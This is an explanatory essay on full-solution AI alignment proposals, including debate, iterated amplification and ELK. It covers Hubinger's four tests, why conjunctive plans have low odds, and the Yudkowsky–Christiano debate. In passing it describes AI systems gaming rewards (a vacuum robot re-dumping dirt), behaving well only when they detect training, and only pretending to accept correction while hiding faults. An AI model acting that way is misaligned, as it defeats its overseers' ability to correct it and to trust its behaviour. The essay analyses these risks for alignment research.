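# Why full-solution alignment proposals stand or fall as a whole, and which of their parts keep their value

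## What is a full-solution alignment proposal?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. Most alignment researchers work on techniques that make a particular failure less likely. A few have tried to design a single scheme that, if all its parts worked, would produce a capable AI system that does what its overseers intend. Such a scheme is a full-solution proposal, and its components are the methods, results and assumptions it uses.

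*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the alignment problem as how to create agents, meaning AI systems that act, that behave as their user intends. This is difficult because developers do not specify the behaviour directly. They train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its output scores well on some measure, and that measure can differ from what the user intended. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Anyone watching the robot would notice this, but it is much harder to score a plan for a national economy or the defence of a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying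 weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because training selects for high scores and more than one aim can produce them. A model that behaves well only while it detects signs of training would score as well as an honest one.

Most current research addresses some part of this. Paul Christiano surveyed the field in *Returning to ARC* (2026), when he became executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. He describes some researchers as studying how misalignment arises in training, so that developers can adjust the training. Others build monitors and controls to stop a misbehaving model from doing harm, or look for better ways to detect misalignment. Christiano thinks this is good work, but he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, a developer with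 an excellent detector might know that a model is misaligned but have no good way to fix it.

A full-solution proposal comes with a bigger claim, that following its steps will produce an aligned system, so we have to judge it differently. A monitor that caught half of all sabotage attempts would be worth having. But if a full-solution proposal is missing one essential step, the remaining steps do not produce a half-aligned system, and may produce one that is capable but not aligned at all.

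People disagree about how much a solution has to deliver, so a proposal could fail the most demanding standard and still meet a lower one. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes the standard as "quite hazy". Its author at first pictured AI systems that people would happily give almost any amount of power, but came to think this was the wrong standard and starts instead from avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. ARC works towards what it calls intent alignment, where a system tries to do what its operators want but may still make mistakes.

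### Four proposals

Assistance games came first. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The researchers offered the game as a formal definition of the alignment problem. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published by BBVA OpenMind, goes further and calls for machines that are explicitly uncertain about human objectives and therefore provably good for people.

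In *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other before a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. They hoped that, if the claim holds, debate could "resolve AI alignment without sacrificing model strength".

Christiano and colleagues followed with iterated amplification in October 2018. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. A new model then learns to imitate this whole process, and the cycle repeats. The method was meant to train AI on tasks that no person could demonstrate or judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented it as a possible "scalable approach to AI safety", but stressed that the only experiments so far were on toy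 problems.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, dates from December 2021. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what a camera will show. They ask how to train the model to report tampering with the camera that its internal workings may register even though the footage looks fine. ELK is strictly a problem, not a method, but it belongs with the other three because ARC put it at the centre of a "plan for solving alignment in the worst case", which should work even if advanced AI turns out in unfavourable ways.

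### Hubinger's four tests

Two years after the debate and amplification papers, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared eleven proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). The list includes several versions of amplification and a version of debate, but not assistance games or ELK, which did not yet exist. Hubinger warns that these are his own versions of the proposals, which the original proposers might not endorse. He asks four questions about each one that he thinks any account of building safe advanced AI by machine learning has to answer.

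Outer alignment is about whether developers would like a model that optimised for the training objective. The vacuum robot is a failure of outer alignment, since its unwanted behaviour is exactly what its reward encourages.

Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the objective rather than some other aim that scored just as well. Suppose the vacuum robot's corrected reward depends on the house being clean at the end of the day, but in every training house the only dirt is in the kitchen. The robot may have learned to clean whole houses or only kitchens, and its training scores would be the same either way.

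Competitiveness is the requirement that a safe method need only slightly more resources than an unsafe one and perform only slightly worse. Hubinger splits it into two parts. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

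Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. If the objective is wrong, a well-trained model will competently pursue the wrong thing. If the objective is right but the model has learned a different aim, the work on the objective is wasted. If training costs too much, a less careful team will finish first, and if the product cannot do what people need, they will build something else that can. Hubinger's extreme example is a proposal to do nothing, which carries no direct risk of catastrophe but leaves the world as it was.

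STEM AI, one of the eleven, is a simple example. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (tools for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that it reasons only about those problems. A model with no understanding of people should be much worse at deceiving them.

Hubinger doubts that a STEM AI would be outer aligned, because the best conceivable solver of STEM problems would probably acquire subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose and set it against people. Inner alignment is also a problem, because a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still build other models that look outside it. Training competitiveness depended, in 2020, on whether early progress in theorem proving and protein folding would carry over to difficult problems. A STEM AI might perform well enough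 for some purposes, such as curing major illnesses, but it could not help align other AI systems, since that work requires thinking about humans. Even a safe STEM AI could leave the world worse off because, as Hubinger points out, the technology it produced might make advanced AI easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be aligned.

The two alignment tests are not fully independent. For STEM AI, Hubinger allows that good enough transparency tools might keep the dangerous behaviour from ever appearing, which would make the system aligned in spite of its objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an early source for the distinction between inner and outer alignment, makes a more general version of this point. It uses the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. If mesa-optimizers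 are likely and hard to prevent, confidence in a highly capable system requires solving both the inner and outer problems. If developers could prevent them, the inner problem would disappear and the outer problem might shrink, because a model that does not optimise is less likely to push a slightly wrong objective to a harmful extreme.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to splitting alignment into inner and outer problems. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), he criticises a strategy with three steps: capture what people want in a loss function (the score that training tries to lower), train the AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner thinks every step involves a needless difficulty or assumption. In his view, the loss function does not have to express what people want, and finding one that a clever agent could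 safely optimise directly looks harder than the alignment problem it was supposed to help solve.

Turner's objection is strong against proposals that rely on a near-perfect objective, but weaker against the requirement that a proposal pass all four tests. Somebody who gives up on the perfect objective still needs a reason to expect training to produce a model with acceptable aims, and that one argument has to replace the separate arguments for outer and inner alignment. The objection also doesn't affect the two competitiveness tests.

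Hubinger also noticed that most of the literature concentrated on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment. He therefore added a component for inner alignment to each of the eleven proposals; the entry for debate is "AI safety via debate with transparency tools". These additions fill a real gap, but each is another part that has to work for the proposal to succeed.

### Conjunctive plans and separable parts

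In a footnote, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) distinguishes two ways subproblems can combine. They combine "conjunctively" when the main problem requires solving all of them, and "disjunctively" when solving any one is enough.

A surprise party is a conjunctive plan. The guests have to keep the secret, a friend has to lure the guest of honour to the house, and everyone else has to get there first. If one person lets the secret slip, there is no surprise, however well the rest goes. Parts of the plan may be disjunctive, as when two friends each promise to bring a cake and one cake is enough.

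The cake is also a separable component, meaning one that people can specify, test and use without the rest of the plan. Somebody can bake it to a recipe, taste it, and serve it on another occasion. The invented errand is not separable, because without the surprise it is a wasted trip. A separable component may still be bad, but people can find out how good it is without waiting to see how the whole plan turns out.

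Under Hubinger's tests, a full-solution proposal must be aligned, affordable and useful all at once. Its components can vary in how separable they are. ARC's overview describes a single research vision but says that some of the pieces "can be independently motivated", which is a claim that those pieces are separable. Whether a given component is separable has to be settled case by case, even when the proposal as a whole must pass every test.

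A proposal fails as a whole, in the sense used here, when it loses its credibility as a complete solution. This is much weaker than being refuted, which would mean that someone had shown no version of the proposal could work. Nobody has shown this for assistance games, debate, iterated amplification or ELK, and critics have mostly given reasons for doubt. Doubt about the whole proposal is a reason to doubt a component only if that component depends on the doubtful part.

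In 2018 Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* paid for doubts of this kind. It awarded $5,000 for points about how hard it would be for an AI to learn corrigibility, or accepting correction, in small pieces. Another $3,000 went to an argument that one step of his scheme, making the amplified system harder to trick than the model it started from, was probably more difficult than it looked, and $2,000 went to a clear account of a design constraint that would make people "less optimistic about my scheme". These are reasons to lower the odds that the scheme works, but they don't prove that it can't.

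One version of a proposal can also come to look less likely to succeed while work on the underlying problem continues. By 2024 ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches to ELK discussed in its 2021 report, but it was still trying to solve ELK by developing a formal theory of why neural networks behave as they do. Christiano returned to lead this research in 2026.

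## What happens to the odds, and to the parts, when every part must work?

Most of the objections that Christiano paid for in 2018 concerned single steps of his scheme. How the steps are related determines how much one such objection should lower our confidence in the whole scheme and in its other steps.

Probability theory has a rule for combining them. The chance that A and B both work is the chance that A works, multiplied by the chance that B works given that A does. For five parts, this product rule becomes:

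P(all five work) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C) × P(E given A, B, C and D)

Parts are independent if finding out whether some of them work gives no information about whether the others do. The "given" clauses then make no difference, and we can multiply five separate probabilities.

Imagine a proposal with five independent parts, each with an even chance of working. The chance that all five work is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.03. If the plan pays 100 when everything works and nothing otherwise, it is worth about 3. Now suppose that the parts are separable and that each working part pays 5 by itself, whatever happens to the others. Each is worth 2.5 on average, so together they are worth 12.5, or four times as much as the plan they were designed for. (The payoffs are invented, of course. If the plan paid 1,000, it would be worth about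 31, and the parts would look like a consolation prize.)

Then somebody shows that one part cannot work. The plan is now worth 0, but the other four parts each still have an even chance of working and are together worth 10, a fifth less than all five were worth before.

If somebody proves that one part works, the whole plan's chance of success doubles, but only from 1 in 32 to 1 in 16. Even after four such proofs, the plan still has an even chance of failing. For the plan to have an even chance from the start, each of the five parts would need about a 0.87 probability of working.

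### When the parts share a premise

Parts designed by the same people for the same plan are often not independent. Suppose all five parts rely on one assumption, such as that a model trained to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they can't. Suppose also that this assumption has an even chance of being true, and that each part works with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false.

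Each part still has a 0.5 probability of working (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1), so someone who examined the parts one at a time would notice no difference from the independent case. But the chance that all five work is now much higher. It is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, if the premise is true, and almost zero if the premise is false. These average about 0.30, so the plan is worth about 30 instead of 3.

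The shared premise is a disadvantage when a part fails. A failure is nine times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true, so the probability we assign to the premise should fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Each of the other parts then works with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The four remaining parts have a total expected value of 3.6, compared with 10 if the parts were independent.

Often the news is vaguer, and people learn that the plan as a whole will not work without learning which part is to blame. That also does much more damage to parts with a shared premise:

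| | Independent parts | Parts with a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five work | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Chance that at least one works | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Credence in each other part after one part fails | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Credence in each part after learning only that the plan fails | 0.48 | 0.29 |

When a plan fails, its independent parts remain almost as credible as before. But a part that shares a premise with the one that failed becomes less credible, even if it doesn't use the failed part, because the failure is evidence against that premise.

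Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques, including debate and iterated amplification, to see whether they could fail under the same conditions. They considered seven such conditions, including collusion between AI systems and a sudden jump in their abilities. All but one of the techniques could fail if models generalise badly from alignment training, for example by behaving well only in situations like those they were trained on. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai also point out that debate and iterated amplification both assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in one process, whereas developers now usually teach a model most of its abilities first and align it afterwards. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call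 it exploratory and uncertain, but it gives some reason to think that parts of different proposals, as well as parts of the same one, could lose credibility together.

Dung and Mai were mainly interested in defence in depth, where developers use several protections so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Ten independent protections that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance of disaster is still one in ten. A shared premise therefore helps a plan that needs every part but weakens a defence that needs only one. In the worked example, it raises the chance that all five parts work from 0.03 to 0.30 but lowers the chance that at least one works from 0.97 to 0.70. If developers reuse components of a failed plan as layers of defence, a premise that made the plan look promising would make the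 layers less reliable together.

### When requirements conflict

Sometimes meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet. Each part may then be achievable by itself although no system could have them all.

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) lists some classic computer science theorems with this shape. One is about databases that keep copies of their data on several machines. If the connection between two machines breaks, each can either keep answering from a copy that may be out of date or refuse to answer until the connection is restored. The designers can have any two of consistency, availability and tolerance of broken connections, but not all three. They could test each property separately, and then every pair, without discovering that the three conflict.

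*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar result, under certain assumptions, for an AI agent that must report its confidence before it acts. A gate approves the action only if the reported confidence is high enough. Ideally the agent would choose the most helpful action, report its confidence accurately and always get approval. But in some situations the agent ought to be unsure about the most helpful action, so an accurate report falls below the threshold. The agent must then exaggerate its confidence, choose a less helpful action or go without approval. With a simple cut-off, it can achieve any two of the three aims by giving up the third.

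Suppose that two of the five parts in the worked example conflict in this way. Each still has an even chance of working when used without the other, so the parts are still worth 12.5 in separate uses, but the plan was worth 0 from the start. The product rule gives the right answer if we use the probability of one part given the other, which is zero, rather than 0.5, the probability of that part working alone. If each of five parts has a probability of 0.5, the probability that all five work together can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the parts are related.

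Most conflicts are less absolute. *Position* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, cannot fully combine three things: representing diverse human values, withstanding attacks and unfamiliar situations, and keeping the computation practical. But it finds that current systems can improve a lot before they reach the theoretical limits. A proof that nobody can meet all three requirements perfectly at once may not matter much to a developer who needs each of them met only fairly well.

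For alignment proposals, the most likely conflict is between safety and competitiveness. STEM AI keeps a model ignorant of people, which makes it worse at deceiving them but also unable to help align other AI systems. Dung and Mai find a similar conflict across their seven techniques. The widely used ones, which require developers to give up little money or performance, share almost all their weaknesses, while the two with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, would require developers to give up the most. This pattern comes from a small sample and doesn't prove that safe methods must require such sacrifices. It does mean that evidence for each part separately is weak evidence for the whole, and that a proposer needs to show the parts working together.

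### Simon's watchmakers

So far we have treated the parts as finished things that either work or don't. But research takes time, and a plan can also fail because something interrupts the work.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make equally complicated watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the unfinished unit he was working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

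Simon supposes a 1 in 100 chance of interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus completes a watch in only 44 of every million attempts, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.000044, and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes about nine in ten of those he starts and loses only about five parts' worth of work at each interruption. Simon concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

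Simon meant the parable to explain how complex organisms could evolve, but he warned that its numerical estimate could not be taken seriously for this purpose because the assumptions were unrealistic. He thought they probably understated the advantage of building in stages. His general point was that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends critically on the number of stable intermediate forms along the way.

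Hora's watch needs all 1,000 of its parts, just as Tempus's does. A plan built from stable subassemblies likewise still needs every part to work, but an interruption can undo less of it. Alignment research gets interrupted too, when funding ends, a team breaks up or developers start training models in a new way. Someone who returns to the work later may have to reconstruct from scratch a half-finished argument that only makes sense as part of a larger scheme, but will still have any method with a clear specification and its own test results.

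The comparison makes alignment research look better than it is, because Hora has built the watch before and knows that his subassemblies fit together. Nobody has built a complete solution to alignment, so researchers may finish an excellent component and then find that it doesn't fit anything. Stability is also weaker than separability. A subassembly of ten gearwheels stays together when Hora answers the phone, but nobody can tell the time with it. The parts in the worked example are worth 5 each only because someone has a use for them outside the plan.

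Making parts separable also takes work. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) estimates the value of a modular product by adding up what each module is worth as an option, meaning something its designers can pursue or drop independently of the rest, and subtracting the cost of making the design modular. In the worked example, separability would be worthwhile if it cost less than 12.5. An alignment researcher who makes parts separable spends time on definitions and tests that the full plan might not have needed.

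### Do long lists of requirements mislead?

Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by listing enough requirements and multiplying their probabilities. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and advised against reasoning this way at all.

His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and given him a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. With two stages left, his chance of winning the nomination was 25% by Silver's estimates but about 75% according to prediction markets.

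Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably failed to use conditional probabilities. If Trump reaches the fifth stage, he has already won the first four, so he is probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed. The same mistake is possible in the worked example. When the five parts share a premise, each success makes that premise more likely, so the correct probabilities to multiply are roughly 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, which give 0.30. A critic who used 0.5 for all five parts would get 0.03, about a tenth of the right answer.

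Another error is to leave out alternative routes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, points out that Trump never had to survive Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he already had enough delegates. If each of the five independent parts had a substitute with its own even chance of working, each requirement would have a 0.75 chance of being met, and the plan's chance of success would rise from 0.03 to 0.24.

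Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so every extra item on the list lowers the total. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, makes this point against a report by Joe Carlsmith that multiplied probabilities to reach a risk of about 5%. Soares argues that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every step will end up near 12.5% with three steps and near 1.5% with six, whatever the subject. Soares's own estimates showed some of the same effect, coming to 77% on a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and about 69% on a six-step version.

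None of this makes it a mistake to break a plan into steps. The example Yudkowsky criticized most harshly was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes to success because they seemed much less likely. In a separate discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke problems into steps all the time.

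Carlsmith's answer to Soares, that the remedy depends on the argument, seems right to me as a matter of method. Some claims really are conjunctive, such as his example that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. In other cases a hidden factor connects the steps, and Carlsmith recommends finding that factor and making it a separate premise.

 

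That is how the worked example treats the assumption about honesty, which gets its own probability before any of the five parts do.

Psychologists have found that people who don't multiply the probabilities tend to overestimate the chance that every part will work. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, which has a probability of 0.50. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, which has a probability of 0.48. Most people preferred the seven draws. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the 90% and don't adjust far enough downwards. They expected the same habit to make people too optimistic about plans, because a plan such as developing a new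 product usually needs a series of things to go right.

Extra detail can make a story seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. The great majority of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, whether or not the two traits are independent, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Doctoral students trained in decision theory made the same mistake. A detailed alignment proposal could mislead people in a similar way, because each added mechanism makes the story more convincing but is also one more thing that has to work.

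A reader who finds every step plausible and concludes that the whole proposal is about as plausible is making the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman describe. If a proposal had a 0.8 chance of passing each of Hubinger's four tests, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing all four would be only 0.41. Yudkowsky's warning is for the critic who lists a dozen ways a proposal could go wrong and multiplies the chances of avoiding each one. That critic should check that the proposal really must avoid all of them, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. The same check applies to a designer's own figures, including Christiano's probabilities for ARC's plan.

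Hubinger's tests show why the correction can raise or lower the odds. Treating outer and inner alignment as two separate requirements may understate the odds, since good enough transparency tools might produce an aligned model despite a flawed objective. But if the methods that make a model safe also make it slow or expensive, the chance that it is competitive given that it is aligned is lower than the chance that it is competitive at all, so even the critic who multiplies the unconditional probabilities overestimates the odds.

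## What must hold at once for iterated amplification to work?

A team can often answer questions that none of its members could answer alone. Iterated amplification applies this idea to a person working with several copies of an AI model. The team's answers are worth training on even if they are only slightly better than the model's own.

### How the loop works

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. Data will not help much, because the results of each choice take about ten years to appear. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person, H, who puts smaller questions to copies of the current model, X. One copy compares how useful the designs would be, another compares their costs, and others look for risks. H then decides how to weigh the answers, which involves value judgments that X is supposed to learn in the process. H can also split the smaller questions,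 for example by dividing cost into construction, maintenance and disruption.

H and the copies together form the amplified system. It is slow, so in a step called distillation, developers train X to give the system's final answer without the consultation. H then works with copies of the improved X, and the round repeats.

A task from the 2018 experiments shows how ability can grow from round to round. Imagine a machine that shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way every time. The question is where a given card will be after, say, 40 shuffles. H can split this in two: find where the card is after 20 shuffles, then find where a card starting from there would be after another 20. At first X answers at random, so H can manage only two or three shuffles, by looking up the machine's rule. X learns to copy those answers. With X's help H can then handle four to seven shuffles, and once X has learned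 these, eight to fifteen. Two more rounds take them to 63, although nobody has ever given X a correct answer for 63 shuffles. (In the real experiments the rounds overlapped, with X chasing an amplified system that kept getting slightly better.)

X receives only the questions and the final answers, so it doesn't have to copy H's method and may find a shortcut. That helps speed, but it means H's approval of every step in the amplified system is weak evidence of how X reaches its answers.

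If everything works, X ends up approximating an enormous organisation made of copies of H. Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes HCH as a person with a machine that answers questions exactly as that person would if they had the machine too.

### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

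AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a loop with the same structure, as Christiano pointed out in 2017 in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The program had one function that suggested moves and another that predicted the winner. To choose a move, it ran 1,600 steps of search guided by both. DeepMind then trained the first function to predict the move the search would pick, which made the next search more powerful. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation.

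But a game of Go ends, and the rules determine who won. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the essay, pointed out that this keeps the program from drifting away from reality. Somebody wins even when both sides play badly, so the program always has a true result to learn from. The transit designs have no such result, and the only standard for them is H's judgment in combining the answers. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification, and more likely to be stable.

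*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) illustrates the difference with a Go-playing network that gets no feedback on who won. The network's moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer, so its designers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, then run that one for longer still. If the original network's play would level off at mediocre however long it ran, this process won't get past that level. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very smart given unlimited time. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he expects people to reach good enough answers that way.

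Putting an outside measure back in would not solve the problem, because a search that maximises a score will exploit any fault in it, as the vacuum robot did when it dumped its dirt. Christiano wanted to replace the search with something more like thinking for longer, so that an agent that starts out close to aligned becomes both more capable and better aligned. The scheme gives up the reliable signal available in Go because most of what people care about has no such signal.

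### Five requirements

For the finished system to be safe and worth using, at least five things have to be true:

- People can split hard thinking into pieces small enough for the model they have.
- Aligned pieces working together form an aligned whole.
- Distillation preserves alignment, including on rare inputs.
- Errors do not build up over many rounds.
- The result is competitive with unsafe systems.

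The case for splitting tasks rests on the idea that big insights are chains of small ones. To illustrate this, Zhu supposes that somebody with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes the work a hundred times slower. Somebody with an IQ of 120 could then still prove it, but would need two billion years. The calculation assumes that a lower IQ only slows people down. If the proof needs an idea that some people could never grasp in pieces, extra time will not help them prove it. Christiano was least confident about this part of his programme, calling the problem "less tractable than the other research problems" in *Capability amplification* (2019).

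Combining agents can introduce aims that no individual agent has. In an example of Zhu's, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents, trying to help, proposes increasing views as a subgoal. Another group, also trying to help but unaware of what the subgoal is for, achieves it by counting every view three times.

Distillation is risky because X only approximates the amplified system. It may match on ordinary questions but differ on a rare one, and one such difference can do serious harm if X is running a power grid. Besides training the new model by imitation, Christiano's overseers would examine its reasoning, auditing it thoroughly at random and punishing anything subversive. They could do this because each new model is stronger than the last one but weaker than the amplified system that trains it. Zhu says people often think Christiano relied on imitation alone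 to carry alignment from round to round.

These audits make the requirements depend on each other. The auditor is an amplified system, so if people can't split hard thinking into pieces, the auditor will be too weak to check distillation. The auditor also needs some way to inspect the model's reasoning. In 2018 this was an open problem, and Christiano was working on it more than on any other.

### How errors build up

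Suppose each round preserves alignment with probability 0.99, and alignment never returns once lost. The probability that the system is still aligned after 20 rounds is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the probability per round is 0.95, the result drops to about 0.36. A 0.9 chance of alignment after 20 rounds requires a probability of about 0.995 per round.

Errors also build up within a single round, because a correct answer usually requires several correct subanswers. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the card-shuffling task. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of question than X was on the level below, and X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated.

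One of Christiano's two remedies is to ask several copies the same question. If each copy is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine copies will be right 98% of the time. But copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

The other remedy is corrigibility. Christiano hoped that a somewhat corrigible model would act to make itself more corrigible, and would consult its overseers when it was uncertain. Errors would then tend to shrink, and the multiplication above would be too pessimistic. If each round still breaks an aligned system with probability 0.05 but repairs a misaligned one half the time, the chance that the system is aligned settles at about 0.91 instead of falling towards zero.

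Iterated amplification depends on the repair rate. A model that only pretended to accept correction would hide its faults from the people trying to repair them, and the faults would again accumulate. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists problems with corrigibility among the obstacles that could "totally kill" his approach: it might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost in amplification. He also lists errors that amplification makes worse, and the possibility that overseers can't recognise catastrophic behaviour even when amplification works well.

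Christiano wanted the extra resources needed for safety to shrink towards zero, as a proportion of the total, as systems became more complex. He would be pessimistic if safety always doubled the resources a system needed, or multiplied them by ten. He would consider the approach doomed if the extra resources grew faster than those needed for the unsafe system.

He nevertheless wrote in 2017 that there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train safe versions of one leading kind of AI system. A commenter on the AlphaGo Zero essay was much more doubtful. They compared the time OpenAI would need to build an aligned advanced AI by amplification with the time it would need to build any advanced AI as fast as possible. They gave a 5% chance that the aligned one would take at most twice as long, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten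 times as long. None of these estimates rests on an experiment, but they show how much of the disagreement was about competitiveness rather than safety.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky wrote his critique in March 2018, and Christiano added replies throughout the text. Yudkowsky mainly argued that the proposal leaves many variables open, such as how exactly the model imitates people and how long each simulated person works, and that no single setting makes the whole scheme work. Whenever he raised one difficulty, Christiano's answer seemed to make another worse. Yudkowsky was arguing that the requirements conflict, so his critique doesn't commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which he had named two years earlier.

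Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real, but thought that any other approach to alignment would also face most of them. He found it more useful to work on them directly than on the more abstract theory that Yudkowsky's institute favoured.

Yudkowsky first disputed the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole produces fluent Chinese. Yudkowsky argued that if the room can understand something the person doesn't, the person's good intentions don't control what the room does with that understanding. He imagined a bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, know no mathematics beyond algebra, and pass messages to each other, and asked whether they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural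 networks. If they did so by operating a larger program they didn't understand, none of them would know whether the program was being used for good or evil.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best. He hoped to build weak agents that contain no such search, and to combine them without introducing any. He conceded that a group of aligned agents could carry out a misaligned search, and that amplification would fail if useful work required one. He thought this depended on whether people can decompose thinking, and that experiments could settle it.

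In the next exchange, Yudkowsky liked the idea that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. Training by reward has no such guarantee. Developers can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would have no such hidden behavior.

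But exact imitation is hard. Yudkowsky points out that a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate people exactly would probably have to be smarter than they are, so developers would need a dangerous superintelligence before they could begin. If they settled for a rougher imitation, they would lose the guarantee, because the system might add harmful behavior that the overseers couldn't detect.

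Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and said he had never planned to depend on it. A rough imitation might make many mistakes, but he aimed to arrange training so that a less intelligent model would be less useful, not malign. This required both methods for preventing disasters on unusual inputs and overseers who could understand the model's reasoning. If either turned out to be impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

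Yudkowsky's last main objection concerned the amount of human work required. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and testing them against real people whenever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that weeding out the dishonest ones could take 14 million samples, each a day of one person's thinking, or about 38,000 years of work in total. Christiano thought mathematical tricks could greatly reduce the number, but he had already become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and said even a tenfold one would be almost hopeless.

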